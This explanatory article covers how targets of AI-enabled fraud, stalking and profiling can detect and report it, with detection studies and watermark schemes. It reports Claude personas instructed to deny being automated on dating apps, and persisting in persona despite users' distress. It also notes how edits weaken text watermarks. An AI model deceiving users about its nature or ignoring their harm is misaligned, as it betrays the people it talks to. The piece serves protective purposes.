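# How targets of AI-enabled harm can detect and report it

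## Why targets seldom know that AI was used

AI-enabled harm is harm that a person, company or state does to somebody with the help of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A swindler has a chatbot write love letters, or uses software to imitate a grandchild's voice on the phone. A stalker asks a chatbot to work out where a former partner now lives. A lender scores applicants with a program, and a security service uses one to sort exiles by their politics. People did all of this before AI existed, and many still do it without AI, so the letter, call or refusal looks much the same to the person who receives it whether or not AI was involved.

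The *target* is the person someone aims the harm at, who usually does not use the AI system involved. The *AI provider* is the company that develops a model or system and offers it to others, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude. The *deployer* is whoever uses the system, whether a lender or a scammer. A *platform* carries content or contact between people, for example a social network, a dating app or a phone network. Many deployers reach a model over the internet, so the provider's servers receive each request and send back each answer. The stored record of this traffic is the *logs*. Some models are *open-weight*, which means anyone can download one and run it on their own machine, where no provider sees how they use it.

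The traces of AI use are in the logs and on the deployer's computer, and the target has access to neither. Even a target who correctly recognises a chatbot's prose cannot tell a genuine suitor from a scammer, because ordinary daters now commonly use chatbots to draft messages to potential matches and interpret the replies, according to AP's *AI Chatbots Hit The Dating Scene, Becoming The Lovelorn's Modern-day Cyrano* (2026).

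### Who sees what

The table shows each party's usual position in three kinds of case, assuming the deployer uses a provider's model over the internet.

| Case | Target | Deployer | AI provider | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, such as a false romance | Messages, photos and calls, and later the missing money | Its instructions to the model, every conversation, the payments | Instructions and replies, seldom the payments | Accounts, contacts and sometimes messages |
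| Stalking by a former partner | Unwanted messages, fake accounts, a person who knows too much | Its own questions and the answers | The same questions and answers, perhaps with the target's name in them | The accounts that send the messages, and any complaint from the target |
| Profiling by a company or state | Often nothing, or only a refusal or a summons | The file or score, and what follows from it | Posts or records that the deployer submits for analysis | Accounts that collect posts or profiles in bulk |

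The AI provider's information about how its system was used is the most valuable to a target, but it has gaps. Some customers use services with "zero data retention", which keep no copy of requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a relay platform for virologists whose operators hid their content this way. Other deployers buy access through resellers, so one customer appears to the provider as a changing set of throwaway accounts.

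In profiling cases, the AI provider may never come across the target. An independent consultant, probably in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and can produce a dossier on any phone number. The models that write the dossiers run on the intelligence service's premises. Anthropic banned the consultant's account but acknowledges that this does not affect the platform. Subscribers get no message from the platform, and nobody outside the intelligence service has a log of its activity.

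Targets may also fail to notice AI when they know the supposed sender. In an operation that Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group, the operators cloned an activist's Telegram account and had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style. They then used Claude to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise that AI was involved in the replies. The operators also analysed some 52,000 archived messages and built psychological files on dozens of people in Iran.

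### A network of dating apps

Deployers can also deliberately hide AI use from targets. One studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time.

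The targets were users in the United States, who swiped through a feed in which about three in four profiles were Claude personas and the rest were real people. Matching and messaging used up a quota, which users refilled by buying coins in the app. Because the studio was selling the conversation itself, it did not need to invent a sick mother or a stranded traveller, as in the classic romance fraud. To the user, such a payment looks like a payment to any other dating app.

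People often test a suspicious match by asking for a video call, and the studio had prepared for this. It recruited gig workers by invitation, put their profiles into the same feed, and paid them per message, video call and social media follow, with a low threshold for cashing out. Unlike Claude, the workers could appear live on video and follow users back from real accounts. But AI still wrote most of their typed messages. A smaller model from another company proposed three replies, the worker tapped one, and that reply took precedence over any automatic one from Claude. A user who got a video call would have correctly concluded that the person was real, but would still have been mistaken about how the app worked.

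For personas with no human behind them, the studio instructed Claude never to disclose that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or calls, and to move each user through a set sequence of conversational stages. Other parts of the system invented likes and profile visitors, and played a pre-recorded "video" when no worker was free. The operators also tracked which users had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot. Anthropic does not describe what they did with this information, but the tracking itself was bad for targets, because a doubt voiced in the chat reached the operators before it could reach anyone who might have acted on it.

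None of the companies involved could easily see the fraud. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money. In a few sampled conversations, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and Claude noted the harm in its written reasoning but still replied in persona. The company that supplied the smaller model saw reply suggestions, ratings of how attractive faces were, and checks on photos and voices. Another model made the profile pictures. The studio showed Apple and Google an interface that was active only while they reviewed the apps. It also varied the code between apps to defeat the similarity checks that would have linked them, and it could use its own server to hide its link to outside payment processors.

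Anthropic banned the accounts. It told the other AI companies whose models the studio had used, and it gave Apple and Google the publisher identities and the details of how the apps evaded review. Its account of the case doesn't mention any message to the 25,000 users, who were the studio's customers, not Anthropic's. It published ten of the brand names, including DORA, ROMI and GRACECHAT, and noted further variants that it could identify only by internal numbers. Someone who had used one of the named apps in April could therefore find out in September that AI was involved, if they happened to read the news. 凤凰网's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese news report published the same day as Anthropic's account, pointed out that the users' ages, the sums they lost, and whether any of them had gone to the police were still missing.

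KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, a local news story from Utah, and CNA's *'They did actually feel real'* (2026), from Singapore, reported the case to a wider public over the following weeks. Both stories stem from Anthropic's investigation. The inner workings of such schemes are generally revealed by someone who has seen the operators' side. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, relied on records that Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil smuggled out of a scam centre in Myanmar, where he was himself a victim of trafficking. He played "Ella", a 28-year-old woman from Singapore, and chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift while supervisors walked among the desks with electric batons. In one month he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries, using software built on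 American companies' AI models. His targets included a widowed tailor in Kurdistan and a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, neither of whom had any way to see how Ella's messages were produced.

### What the crime figures count

Targets who do not know that AI was used cannot report it, so official statistics miss its use in those cases. The best-known count comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), through which the FBI, the US federal police, takes complaints about online crime. IC3's brochure lists $20.877 billion in reported losses for 2025, including $8.6 billion from investment fraud. The full *2025 IC3 Annual Report* has a section on AI, the first according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). It counts 22,364 AI-related complaints out of 1,008,597, about 2%, with losses of $893 million.

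The FBI counts a complaint as "AI related" if the "information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)". This label is a descriptor, used only for tracking. Each complaint has one crime type, such as extortion or identity theft, and may also have descriptors. Analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and can add descriptive data, but the definition doesn't require anyone to examine the messages or recordings or to ask an AI provider. If somebody bought coins on one of the studio's apps and complained that no match would ever meet, the complaint would appear in the figures as romance fraud or undelivered goods.

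The share of complaints that mention AI varies a good deal by crime. The percentages below follow from the FBI's totals.

| Crime type, 2025 | All complaints | With a reference to AI | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
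| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |

Business email compromise is a fraud in which someone poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. The FBI warns that chat generators can quickly produce official-sounding emails in a chief executive's name, and a fluent email doesn't show whether AI wrote it. The recorded share of these frauds involving AI, one in 180, probably reflects how often recipients noticed AI rather than how often it was used. The romance row is doubtful for the same reason. The studio's personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, more than the number of romance complaints the FBI received in all of 2025, though talking to a persona doesn't mean losing money to one.

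The FBI concludes that many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far AI may be involved, because AI-tagged losses came to $632 million while all losses exceeded $8 billion. The conclusion is probably right, but the difference does not prove it, because some of the remaining losses went to swindlers who used no AI. The difference is only an upper limit on the AI-related losses that were not tagged. The tag can also overcount. By its definition, it would include a complaint about a bogus fund that merely promised profits from AI trading, or one from a person who mistook a human for a bot. Investment fraud has the highest share in the table, and some of that may come from fraudsters who advertise AI trading. SecureWorld, in *FBI* (2026), calls the $893 million a floor. That seems fair as a rough judgement, since targets have many ways to miss AI and few to imagine it, but it is not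 a strict lower bound.

Complainants over 60 mentioned AI in 1.6% of cases, compared with 2.7% for those aged 17 or younger. Criminals may use AI less against older people, or older people may recognise it less often, and a count of mentions cannot distinguish between these explanations. The FBI did not record the AI descriptor for people over 60 in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to examine. Next year's figure may well rise simply because more complainants have learned to suspect AI.

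Scaling up the reported losses does not fix the undercount. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, over seven times what they reported, and puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion (beSpacific, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026). The second figure is almost exactly the FBI's $893 million multiplied by the same factor. That factor allows for people who never file a complaint, but it appears to make no allowance for those who file one without mentioning AI because they never knew it was used.

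### When it matters to know

A target who is about to send money, or has just sent it, can wait to find out whether AI was used. IC3 asks complainants to keep original emails, letters and receipts, the details of each transaction, and the bank accounts, addresses, websites and phone numbers that the criminals used. It also advises them to contact their bank. Targets can collect this information without knowing whether a person or a program wrote the messages, and a bank can use it to try to stop a transfer. Spending hours proving that a voice was synthetic gives the criminals more time to move the money.

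The question can even do harm at this stage. A target who asks "is this a real person?" and gets a live video call may take the call as proof of honesty, and the studio paid its gig workers to provide that reassurance. Better questions are whether the sender wants money and whether the story checks out through another channel.

The AI's role starts to matter later, first as evidence. Logs can contain the deployer's instructions, which reveal intent in a way that messages seldom do. No single chat on the dating apps exposed the fraud, but an investigator can recognize it by comparing the order never to disclose the automation with the studio's promise of a fully human service. To request such a record, the police or a court must know that it exists and which company holds it.

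Where a target can report the harm depends on the same knowledge. An AI provider can close an account, but the dating app users could not have known that Claude wrote to them, let alone that two other models were also used. If the model is open-weight, no provider can look up the user or cut off access, so the target can only report to the platform, the bank or the police.

Legal remedies depend on the target knowing that AI was used, especially in profiling, where the use of AI may be the whole complaint. Some laws require callers to disclose an artificial voice, and others give people the right to an explanation or a human review when a machine made the decision. A loan applicant who thinks a loan officer turned them down has no reason to invoke such a right, and the lender has little reason to mention it unless the law requires it.

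## Judging by eye, ear or detection software

Without the deployer's logs, a target has only the content to go on, such as a voice on the phone, a profile picture, a video clip or a chat. Researchers have measured how well people and programs can tell from content alone whether AI made it. Each result has a *hit rate*, the share of AI-made items called AI-made, and a *false-alarm rate*, the share of genuine items called AI-made. Neither means much alone, because someone who calls everything fake has a perfect hit rate. For someone who guesses, the two rates are equal.

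### Voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, using only each speaker's recorded responses to two prompts. They played 40 clips averaging about five seconds, half of them real, to each of 300 listeners and asked which were AI. Listeners identified 60.8% of the clones but also mistook 32.6% of the real voices for AI. They did somewhat better with longer clips and unscripted speech, so a real conversation may give a target more clues than these clips did.

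A grandparent on the phone has a different task: deciding whether the voice belongs to the grandchild. Barrington and colleagues tested a similar task by asking another 304 listeners whether two clips came from the same person, without telling them that some voices might be AI. The median listener matched a clone to its original in 83% of pairs, but mistook two similar-sounding people for the same speaker in only 11%. In *VIPBench* (2026), a benchmark with 1,290 listeners, people identified a clone as its source speaker about 59% of the time and confused two different real speakers 26% of the time. The listeners in the Barrington experiment did not know the speakers, so it does not show how often a clone would fool a relative.

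Clones are harder to detect than other synthetic voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 British listeners on a mix of 40 human voices, clones of the same people, and 40 generic voices that ElevenLabs had invented. The listeners judged 61% of the generic voices to be AI, but only 30% of the clones, about the same as the 28% of human voices. Their judgements of real voices depended on what else they heard. In an earlier experiment, listeners accepted 81% of the human recordings as real when the other voices were generic. When the other voices were clones, a new group accepted only 62% of the same recordings.

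People have also become more suspicious of real voices. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 players judged real clips and fakes from 138 voice systems and learned the answer after each round. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, about the same share as in a similar game in 2021, but they mistook 35.9% of the real clips for fakes, up from 27.3%. They caught only 61.3% of the fakes made with commercial services, which any scammer can buy. Overall accuracy rose slightly with practice, from 67% in a player's first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, and levelled off at about twenty.

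For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote the opening lines of four fraudulent calls, about a bank, a tax debt, a lottery and a prize, and had both AI voices and human speakers deliver them. The 22 American listeners got 37.5% right, but this can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. A separate analysis put the listeners' ability to tell the voices apart at about zero. The nine who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes misjudged 9.6 of the 16 clips on average, compared with 10 for the whole group. The sample is too small for exact figures. Listeners took "um", pauses and stumbles as signs of a human, although the researchers had written the same stumbles into the scripts for both kinds of voice. Some thought a clear, smooth delivery sounded artificial.

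Listeners in experiments that ask them to sort real voices from fake ones know that some are fake, but someone answering the phone usually doesn't. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an experiment in which telling people beforehand that they might hear synthetic speech affected how well they recognised it. Targets therefore probably detect fake voices less often than laboratory results suggest.

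### Faces and video

People can still do well at spotting AI-generated pictures when the generator has a recognisable style. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, showed 1,664 people 20 portraits each, some real and some made by ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3 in July 2025. Participants got 85.2% right. Accuracy fell with age, by 0.6 percentage points per year among people using a phone and 0.2 points on a computer. On that trend, a 65-year-old with a phone would score about 24 points below a 25-year-old with one. Women in their sixties who used phones scored 16 points below men of the same age. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports the opposite result for ChatGPT images of celebrities, viewed on screens larger than a phone's. Kim and Kim call their figures a time-stamped snapshot, and it would be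 unwise to rely on them for next year's profile pictures.

Viewers now miss many AI-generated videos. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed silent five-second clips of one person speaking to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly technical students. The volunteers caught 52.6% of the clips from seven recent generators, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other test collections. They mistook genuine videos for fakes at about the same rate in all three. One model from the company Lightricks made its clips by animating the first frame of genuine videos. Viewers called 25% of these clips fake and 24% of the genuine videos fake, so they effectively couldn't tell the two apart.

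Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people without professional video experience to judge 36 silent clips of film scenes, historical footage and nature. Here the animated still images were the easiest fakes to catch, at 79%, and clips made from a text description were the hardest, at 43%. The animated images came from an earlier Lightricks model, which may explain the contrast with the other experiment, but the subjects of the clips also differed. Either way, a viewer who had learned in one experiment that animated stills look wrong would have done badly in the other.

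The rates below are comparable only in part, because the clips and the listeners differ.

| Experiment | Participants | Fakes | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Voice clones | 60.8% | 32.6% |
| Lavan and colleagues, mixed experiment | 50 | Voice clones | 30% | 28% |
| Lavan and colleagues, mixed experiment | 50 | Generic AI voices | 61% | 28% |
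| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 138 voice systems | 71.2% | 35.9% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | Video, three techniques | 57% | 36% |
| Shykula and colleagues | about 118 | Video, seven generators | 52.6% | 24.0% |

### Written messages

Experiments with text have mostly measured whether people act on a message, which matters more to a target than whether they can identify its author. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes a trial of spear phishing, fraudulent email written for a particular recipient. In the control group, 12% clicked the link in an ordinary phishing email. The figure was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails an AI system wrote without help, and 56% when a person could correct the AI's drafts. The old advice to look for clumsy wording gives no protection against such emails.

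Romance fraud takes longer, and *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reproduced its first week. Participants, who believed they were in a study of how people form relationships online, chatted for seven days with two partners, one human and one AI. Both partners followed an agenda the researchers drew from scam playbooks and victims' chats. The researchers instructed the AI to deny being an AI if asked, and participants learned the truth only at the end. The dating-app studio gave Claude a similar instruction. Whoever deploys a chatbot decides how it answers "are you a bot?", so a denial is not evidence that the target is talking to a human.

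### How detection software works

Detection software estimates from the content alone whether AI made it. (Programs that look for a hidden watermark work differently, and a positive result from them can be much more reliable.) The developer collects labelled examples of genuine and AI-made content and adjusts the program until it separates the two. Given a new file, the program produces a score, often between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the file counts as fake. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the program to miss more fakes.

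A score of 0.9 means that the file resembles the fakes in the training examples more than the genuine items. It can be read as a 90% chance that the file is fake only if someone has calibrated the score by checking, on similar material, how often files with that score turn out to be fake.

Researchers often report the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where the percentage of fakes the program misses equals the percentage of genuine items it wrongly flags. Accuracy can mislead when a test has far more fakes than genuine items, or the reverse. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 image detectors on 79 fakes and 21 real pictures. A program that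 always answered "fake" would be 79% accurate on that set. Commercial services did best overall, but some tools that ranked the images well still made poor decisions at their default threshold.

Detectors lose much of their accuracy outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages, that users of social media and of a free checking site, TrueMedia.org, had flagged as suspicious in 2024. On this material, the AUC of open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than in their developers' published tests. No open-source detector scored above 0.58 without retraining. Users tended to submit what they could not judge themselves, so the collection is harder to classify than typical social media content, but a worried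 target would also submit hard cases.

Commercial tools did better, but none reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). The gap between free and paid tools may be smaller than it looks. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025), Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung retuned a simple open detector that then scored 81% on the same collection, compared with 82% for the leading commercial detector.

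Detectors can also fail on videos from newer generators. Shykula and colleagues tested nine video detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The two that did best on another collection of face fakes, with AUCs of 0.94 and 0.92, fell to 0.50 and 0.63 on the recent videos. The researchers then retrained one detector on clips from a single new generator. Its average AUC on the test videos rose from 0.76 to 0.82, and it became very good at detecting clips from three of the four commercial generators. Retraining on clips from a different generator lowered the average to 0.72. Developers can thus improve a detector's performance on some new generators by retraining it, but they cannot easily tell in advance which ones.

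Software can still detect fakes that people miss. Three of the detectors had AUCs of about 0.8 on the animated clips that viewers could not tell from genuine video. In the listening game, Müller and Choong's detector was 94.5% accurate overall and at least about 84% accurate for every family of voice system. But the clips came from published research collections, and the developers had trained the detector partly on public data.

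Telephone calls are a harder case because the network compresses speech and discards much of the detail that detectors use. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, built a simple detector from 36 measurements of each recording. Its equal error rate was 9.5% on clean speech and 23.5% after compression. The rate for a version that used only four measurements, all related to the lowest resonance of the voice, rose from 17.0% to 22.9%, so the two were about equally bad on compressed speech.

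False alarms depend heavily on where the developer sets the detector's threshold. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran twelve image detectors on 9,115 real smartphone photos. With thresholds set on images from an older kind of generator, several detectors flagged at most 11% of the photos. With thresholds reset on modern AI images, the same detectors flagged between 17% and 91%. The photos came mostly from older phones, which process images less heavily than current ones. In *Is this real?*, a detection algorithm caught 83% of fake videos but also flagged 86% of the real ones. Human participants were better at telling the two apart, though they caught only 50% of the fakes and wrongly suspected 25% of the real videos.

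### What a flag is worth

Most of a good detector's alarms can be false when cloned calls are rare. Suppose a program catches 95% of cloned calls and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. If 1 call in 100 is cloned, then out of 10,000 calls it flags 95 of the 100 clones and 495 of the 9,900 real calls, so only about 16% of the flagged calls are cloned. If half of the calls are cloned, it flags 4,750 clones and 250 real calls, so 95% of the flagged calls are cloned.

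In general, if *p* is the share of fakes among the items, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged item is fake is

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table applies this formula to the imagined detector and to three measured results, one of which concerns images, not calls.

| Who or what judges | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flag is right if 1 item in 100 is fake | Flag is right if half are fake |
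|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector in the example | 95% | 5% | 16% | 95% |
| Simple detector on compressed speech (Sukhdeve and colleagues) | 76.5% | 23.5% | 3% | 77% |
| Best of twelve image detectors, at 5% false alarms (von Stryk and Keuper) | 13.5% | 5% | 3% | 73% |
| Human listeners (Barrington and colleagues) | 60.8% | 32.6% | 2% | 65% |

The same calculation is simpler with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an item is fake by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 19 for the detector in the example. Odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99. For the simple detector on compressed speech, the multiplier is only about 3.3. A flag from a second program does not multiply the odds by another 19 if both programs were trained on similar examples, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

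A phone company that scans every call is in the first situation, since cloned calls are presumably rare among all calls. Someone who has just heard a grandchild beg for bail money is probably closer to the second. Nobody knows the true share of calls that are cloned, and it can't be calculated from the FBI's complaint figures. The lack of a flag is evidence only against cloning. In the example with 1 cloned call in 100, only 5 of the 9,410 unflagged calls are clones, but the program would also pass any human impostor, who could take the same money.

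### Checks that do not depend on spotting AI

Advice to look for flaws goes out of date with each generation of models. In Kim and Kim's study, participants who relied on skin texture or a painting-like look did slightly better than others, by four and two points respectively, but the images came from July 2025 generators. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that people with exceptional memory for faces were better than others at spotting synthetic ones, and noted that training programmes for everyone else have had mixed results. Their training pointed out rendering errors in images from generative adversarial networks, an older technique, and current generators may not make the same errors.

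A target can also hang up and call back on a number they already had, ask for a code word the family agreed on beforehand, or wait before paying. These habits work the same way whether the caller is a program, a person reading from a script or a real relative. None of the experiments above measured whether the habits reduce losses, so the argument for them is based on how they work.

Calling back works because a cloned voice doesn't give the caller control of the relative's phone. The target has to use the number in their own contacts, since the caller may supply a false one. The same check works for business payments. Müller and Choong cite the case of a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. A call to the real officer's usual number would have tested the request without anyone having to judge whether the video was real. The check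 fails if the criminal has taken over the account used for it. The operators who cloned an Iranian activist's Telegram account would have answered any question his contacts sent there, so the target should check through a different service.

A scammer who has copied a relative's voice still needs to know the family's code word. Families should agree on the word in person, because anyone who has read their messages could find it there. A frightened relative may forget it, so a wrong answer doesn't prove fraud, but it is a reason to call the relative back.

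Waiting requires no skill, and it gives the target time to reach someone else and the bank time to question the transfer. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often went along with scam calls even though they had said they were suspicious. Since suspicion alone evidently doesn't stop a payment, a rule that the family set in advance, such as never sending money during the call that asks for it, may do more. In a real emergency, though, an hour's delay could matter.

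For a dating profile or a news clip, the equivalent is to look for the source. A reverse image search can reveal that a profile picture belongs to someone else. If AI made the face from scratch, there will be no earlier copy to find, so a search with no matches does not show that the profile is genuine.

### Scores and recordings as evidence

A detector's score is weak evidence to take to the police, and researchers who build test collections also treat it as weak. The seven people who labelled the Deepfake-Eval-2024 files searched for the original source, compared it with the suspicious copy, consulted fact-checkers, and looked for signs such as lips out of time with speech. They never relied on detectors alone. For audio they could not trace, they required audible signs of fakery and a "fake" result from at least two commercial detectors. When their team leader rechecked a sample, the new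 label differed from the original for 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of audio files and 9% of images, mostly because one of the two labellers had chosen "unknown".

An investigator can follow much the same procedure, and it helps to have the original file, since forwarding a recording through a messaging app often compresses it again. If a detector's result reaches a court, its error rate matters. Under the US Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, federal judges deciding whether to admit expert evidence may consider a method's known or potential error rate. The relevant rate is the one for similar material, such as compressed phone calls in the same language, at the threshold the expert used. A rate measured on a vendor's clean test recordings is a poor guide to it. The base rate matters too, because the court must combine the flag with everything else it knows about the case.

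Showing that a recording is fake may not undo its effect. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports an experiment in which people watched a video incriminating a woman called Amelia Palmer. Of those who saw a deepfake without any warning, 87.5% believed she was guilty, about the same as for a real video. Of those specifically warned that the video was fake, 56% still believed she was guilty. People falsely incriminated by a deepfake therefore need evidence of what really happened, as well as proof that the video is synthetic.

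Genuine recordings can also be dismissed as fake. A stalker whose threats are on a voicemail can claim that the target cloned his voice. Researchers call the advantage that wrongdoers gain from such doubts the *liar's dividend*. Players in Müller and Choong's game called more than a third of genuine clips fake, and the researchers warn that audio may lose value in legal proceedings even where nobody has faked anything. Software can also cast doubt on real evidence. Von Stryk and Keuper's detectors wrongly flagged pictures from the kind of device a target would use to photograph a smashed door.

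Records other than the recording itself can answer the accusation that the target faked it. If the phone company's data show that the accused's phone made the call at that minute, the claim of a cloned voice is hard to defend, because the target would also have needed his phone. The target should keep the voicemail on the phone or the provider's server until the police have copied it, and should ask for the call records early, before the company deletes them.

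## Watermarks and provenance records

Many AI providers now mark their output on purpose, adding to the accidental traces that detection software looks for. A *watermark* is a hidden statistical signal in the words, pixels or sound themselves, which a matching detector can find. A *provenance record* is signed data attached to a file, describing how someone made and edited it. Either mark can reveal which company's system was involved, and so who may hold the logs, which detection software can seldom do.

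### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random. Often several tokens would fit. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where either "overcast" or "grey" would fit and a random number determines which one is used. A text watermark uses a secret key to influence these choices.

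In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the scheme that is easiest to follow, which *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) restates. Before each token, the software uses the key and the preceding words to compute a *green list*, which contains a fixed share of the vocabulary. The list looks random to anyone without the key, but the same key and preceding words always produce the same list. The list changes at every step, so the scheme never favours a particular word throughout a text.

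The model gives each possible next token a score, and the software then makes green tokens more likely by adding a fixed bonus, δ, to their scores before converting all the scores into probabilities. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, a bonus of 2 raises the green token's chance from 50% to 88%. If a non-green token has a 99.9% chance and a green one has the remaining 0.1%, the same bonus raises the green token's chance only to 0.7%. Sums, quotations and computer code leave the model little choice of tokens, so they carry little or no watermark.

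The detector has the key and can work out which tokens of a finished text were on their green lists. It counts them and compares the count with what chance would give:

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

Here *T* is the number of tokens tested, *g* is how many of them were green, and *γ* (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. Text without the mark should contain about *γT* green tokens. The square root is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from that number. So *z* is how many standard deviations *g* is above *γT*.

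Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step (*γ* = 0.5) and the watermark raises the green share of the text to 64%. In a passage of 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, 128 tokens are green, compared with 100 expected by chance. The standard deviation is 7.07, so *z* is 3.96. Unmarked text would score this high about once in 27,000 passages. In a passage of 25 tokens, 16 are green, compared with 12.5 expected by chance. The standard deviation is 2.5, so *z* is 1.4, and unmarked text would score this high about once in 12 passages.

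Both passages contain the same proportion of green tokens, but only the longer one is evidence of a watermark. At a green share of 64%, the expected *z* is 0.28 times the square root of the length, so a text must be four times as long to double it. A text needs about 70 tokens for its expected *z* to reach even a lenient threshold that allows 1% false alarms. At that length, the detector would still miss about half of the marked texts because the count of green tokens varies from text to text. "Hi Mum, I've dropped my phone, this is my new number" is far too short for any detector to test.

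The odds of 1 in 12 make the evidence look slightly stronger than it is, because they come from a smooth curve that only approximates the count. An exact calculation, the same as for heads in 25 coin tosses, gives about 1 in 9. For the longer passage, it gives about 1 in 22,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also notes that the *z* formula leads to more false alarms than expected.

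Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates why a watermark is hard to detect in a short text. Its example is a 55-word paragraph with only eight places where another word would have worked as well. Seven of the eight match the key in the marked version, and four match in an ordinary version. However, one in 28 ordinary paragraphs with eight such places would match in seven or more by chance.

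### Text watermarks in use

Green lists slightly change what a model tends to write. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which uses a knockout tournament instead. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, so the model might have written any of them anyway, and pairs them off. In each round, a number computed from the key and the preceding words decides which candidate in each pair advances, and the final winner is added to the text. The detector recomputes those numbers for the words in a text and checks whether they are higher on average than in unmarked writing. Claude's watermark is a version of this method.

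OpenAI built its own watermark, called textGrain. Xiang Li, the first author of the technical paper, explains it in a Chinese science newspaper (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*) using the example of a model that is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half cut it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the chance is still 50%. But with any one key, the choices lean in a direction that a detector with the same key can test for. The software still makes a random draw, so the same question can produce different answers.

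OpenAI has published detection rates for its text watermark. At a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Detection was substantially worse on mathematical passages. Editing also weakens the signal quickly. 樊 reports that detection on 400-token texts fell from 92% to 66% when a tenth of the words changed, and to 17% when a quarter did. A scammer who rewrites a chatbot's draft in his own words may well remove the mark without meaning to.

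Detection also depends on the language. OpenAI translated 500 English prompts into the other 23 official EU languages and compared detection rates on the answers, again at a 1% false alarm rate. The rates ranged from 42.2% for Romanian to 69.0% for Spanish, before the company strengthened the signal for languages where detection was weaker. At those rates, a test is less likely to flag a scam message in Romanian than one in Spanish, even if the same system wrote both.

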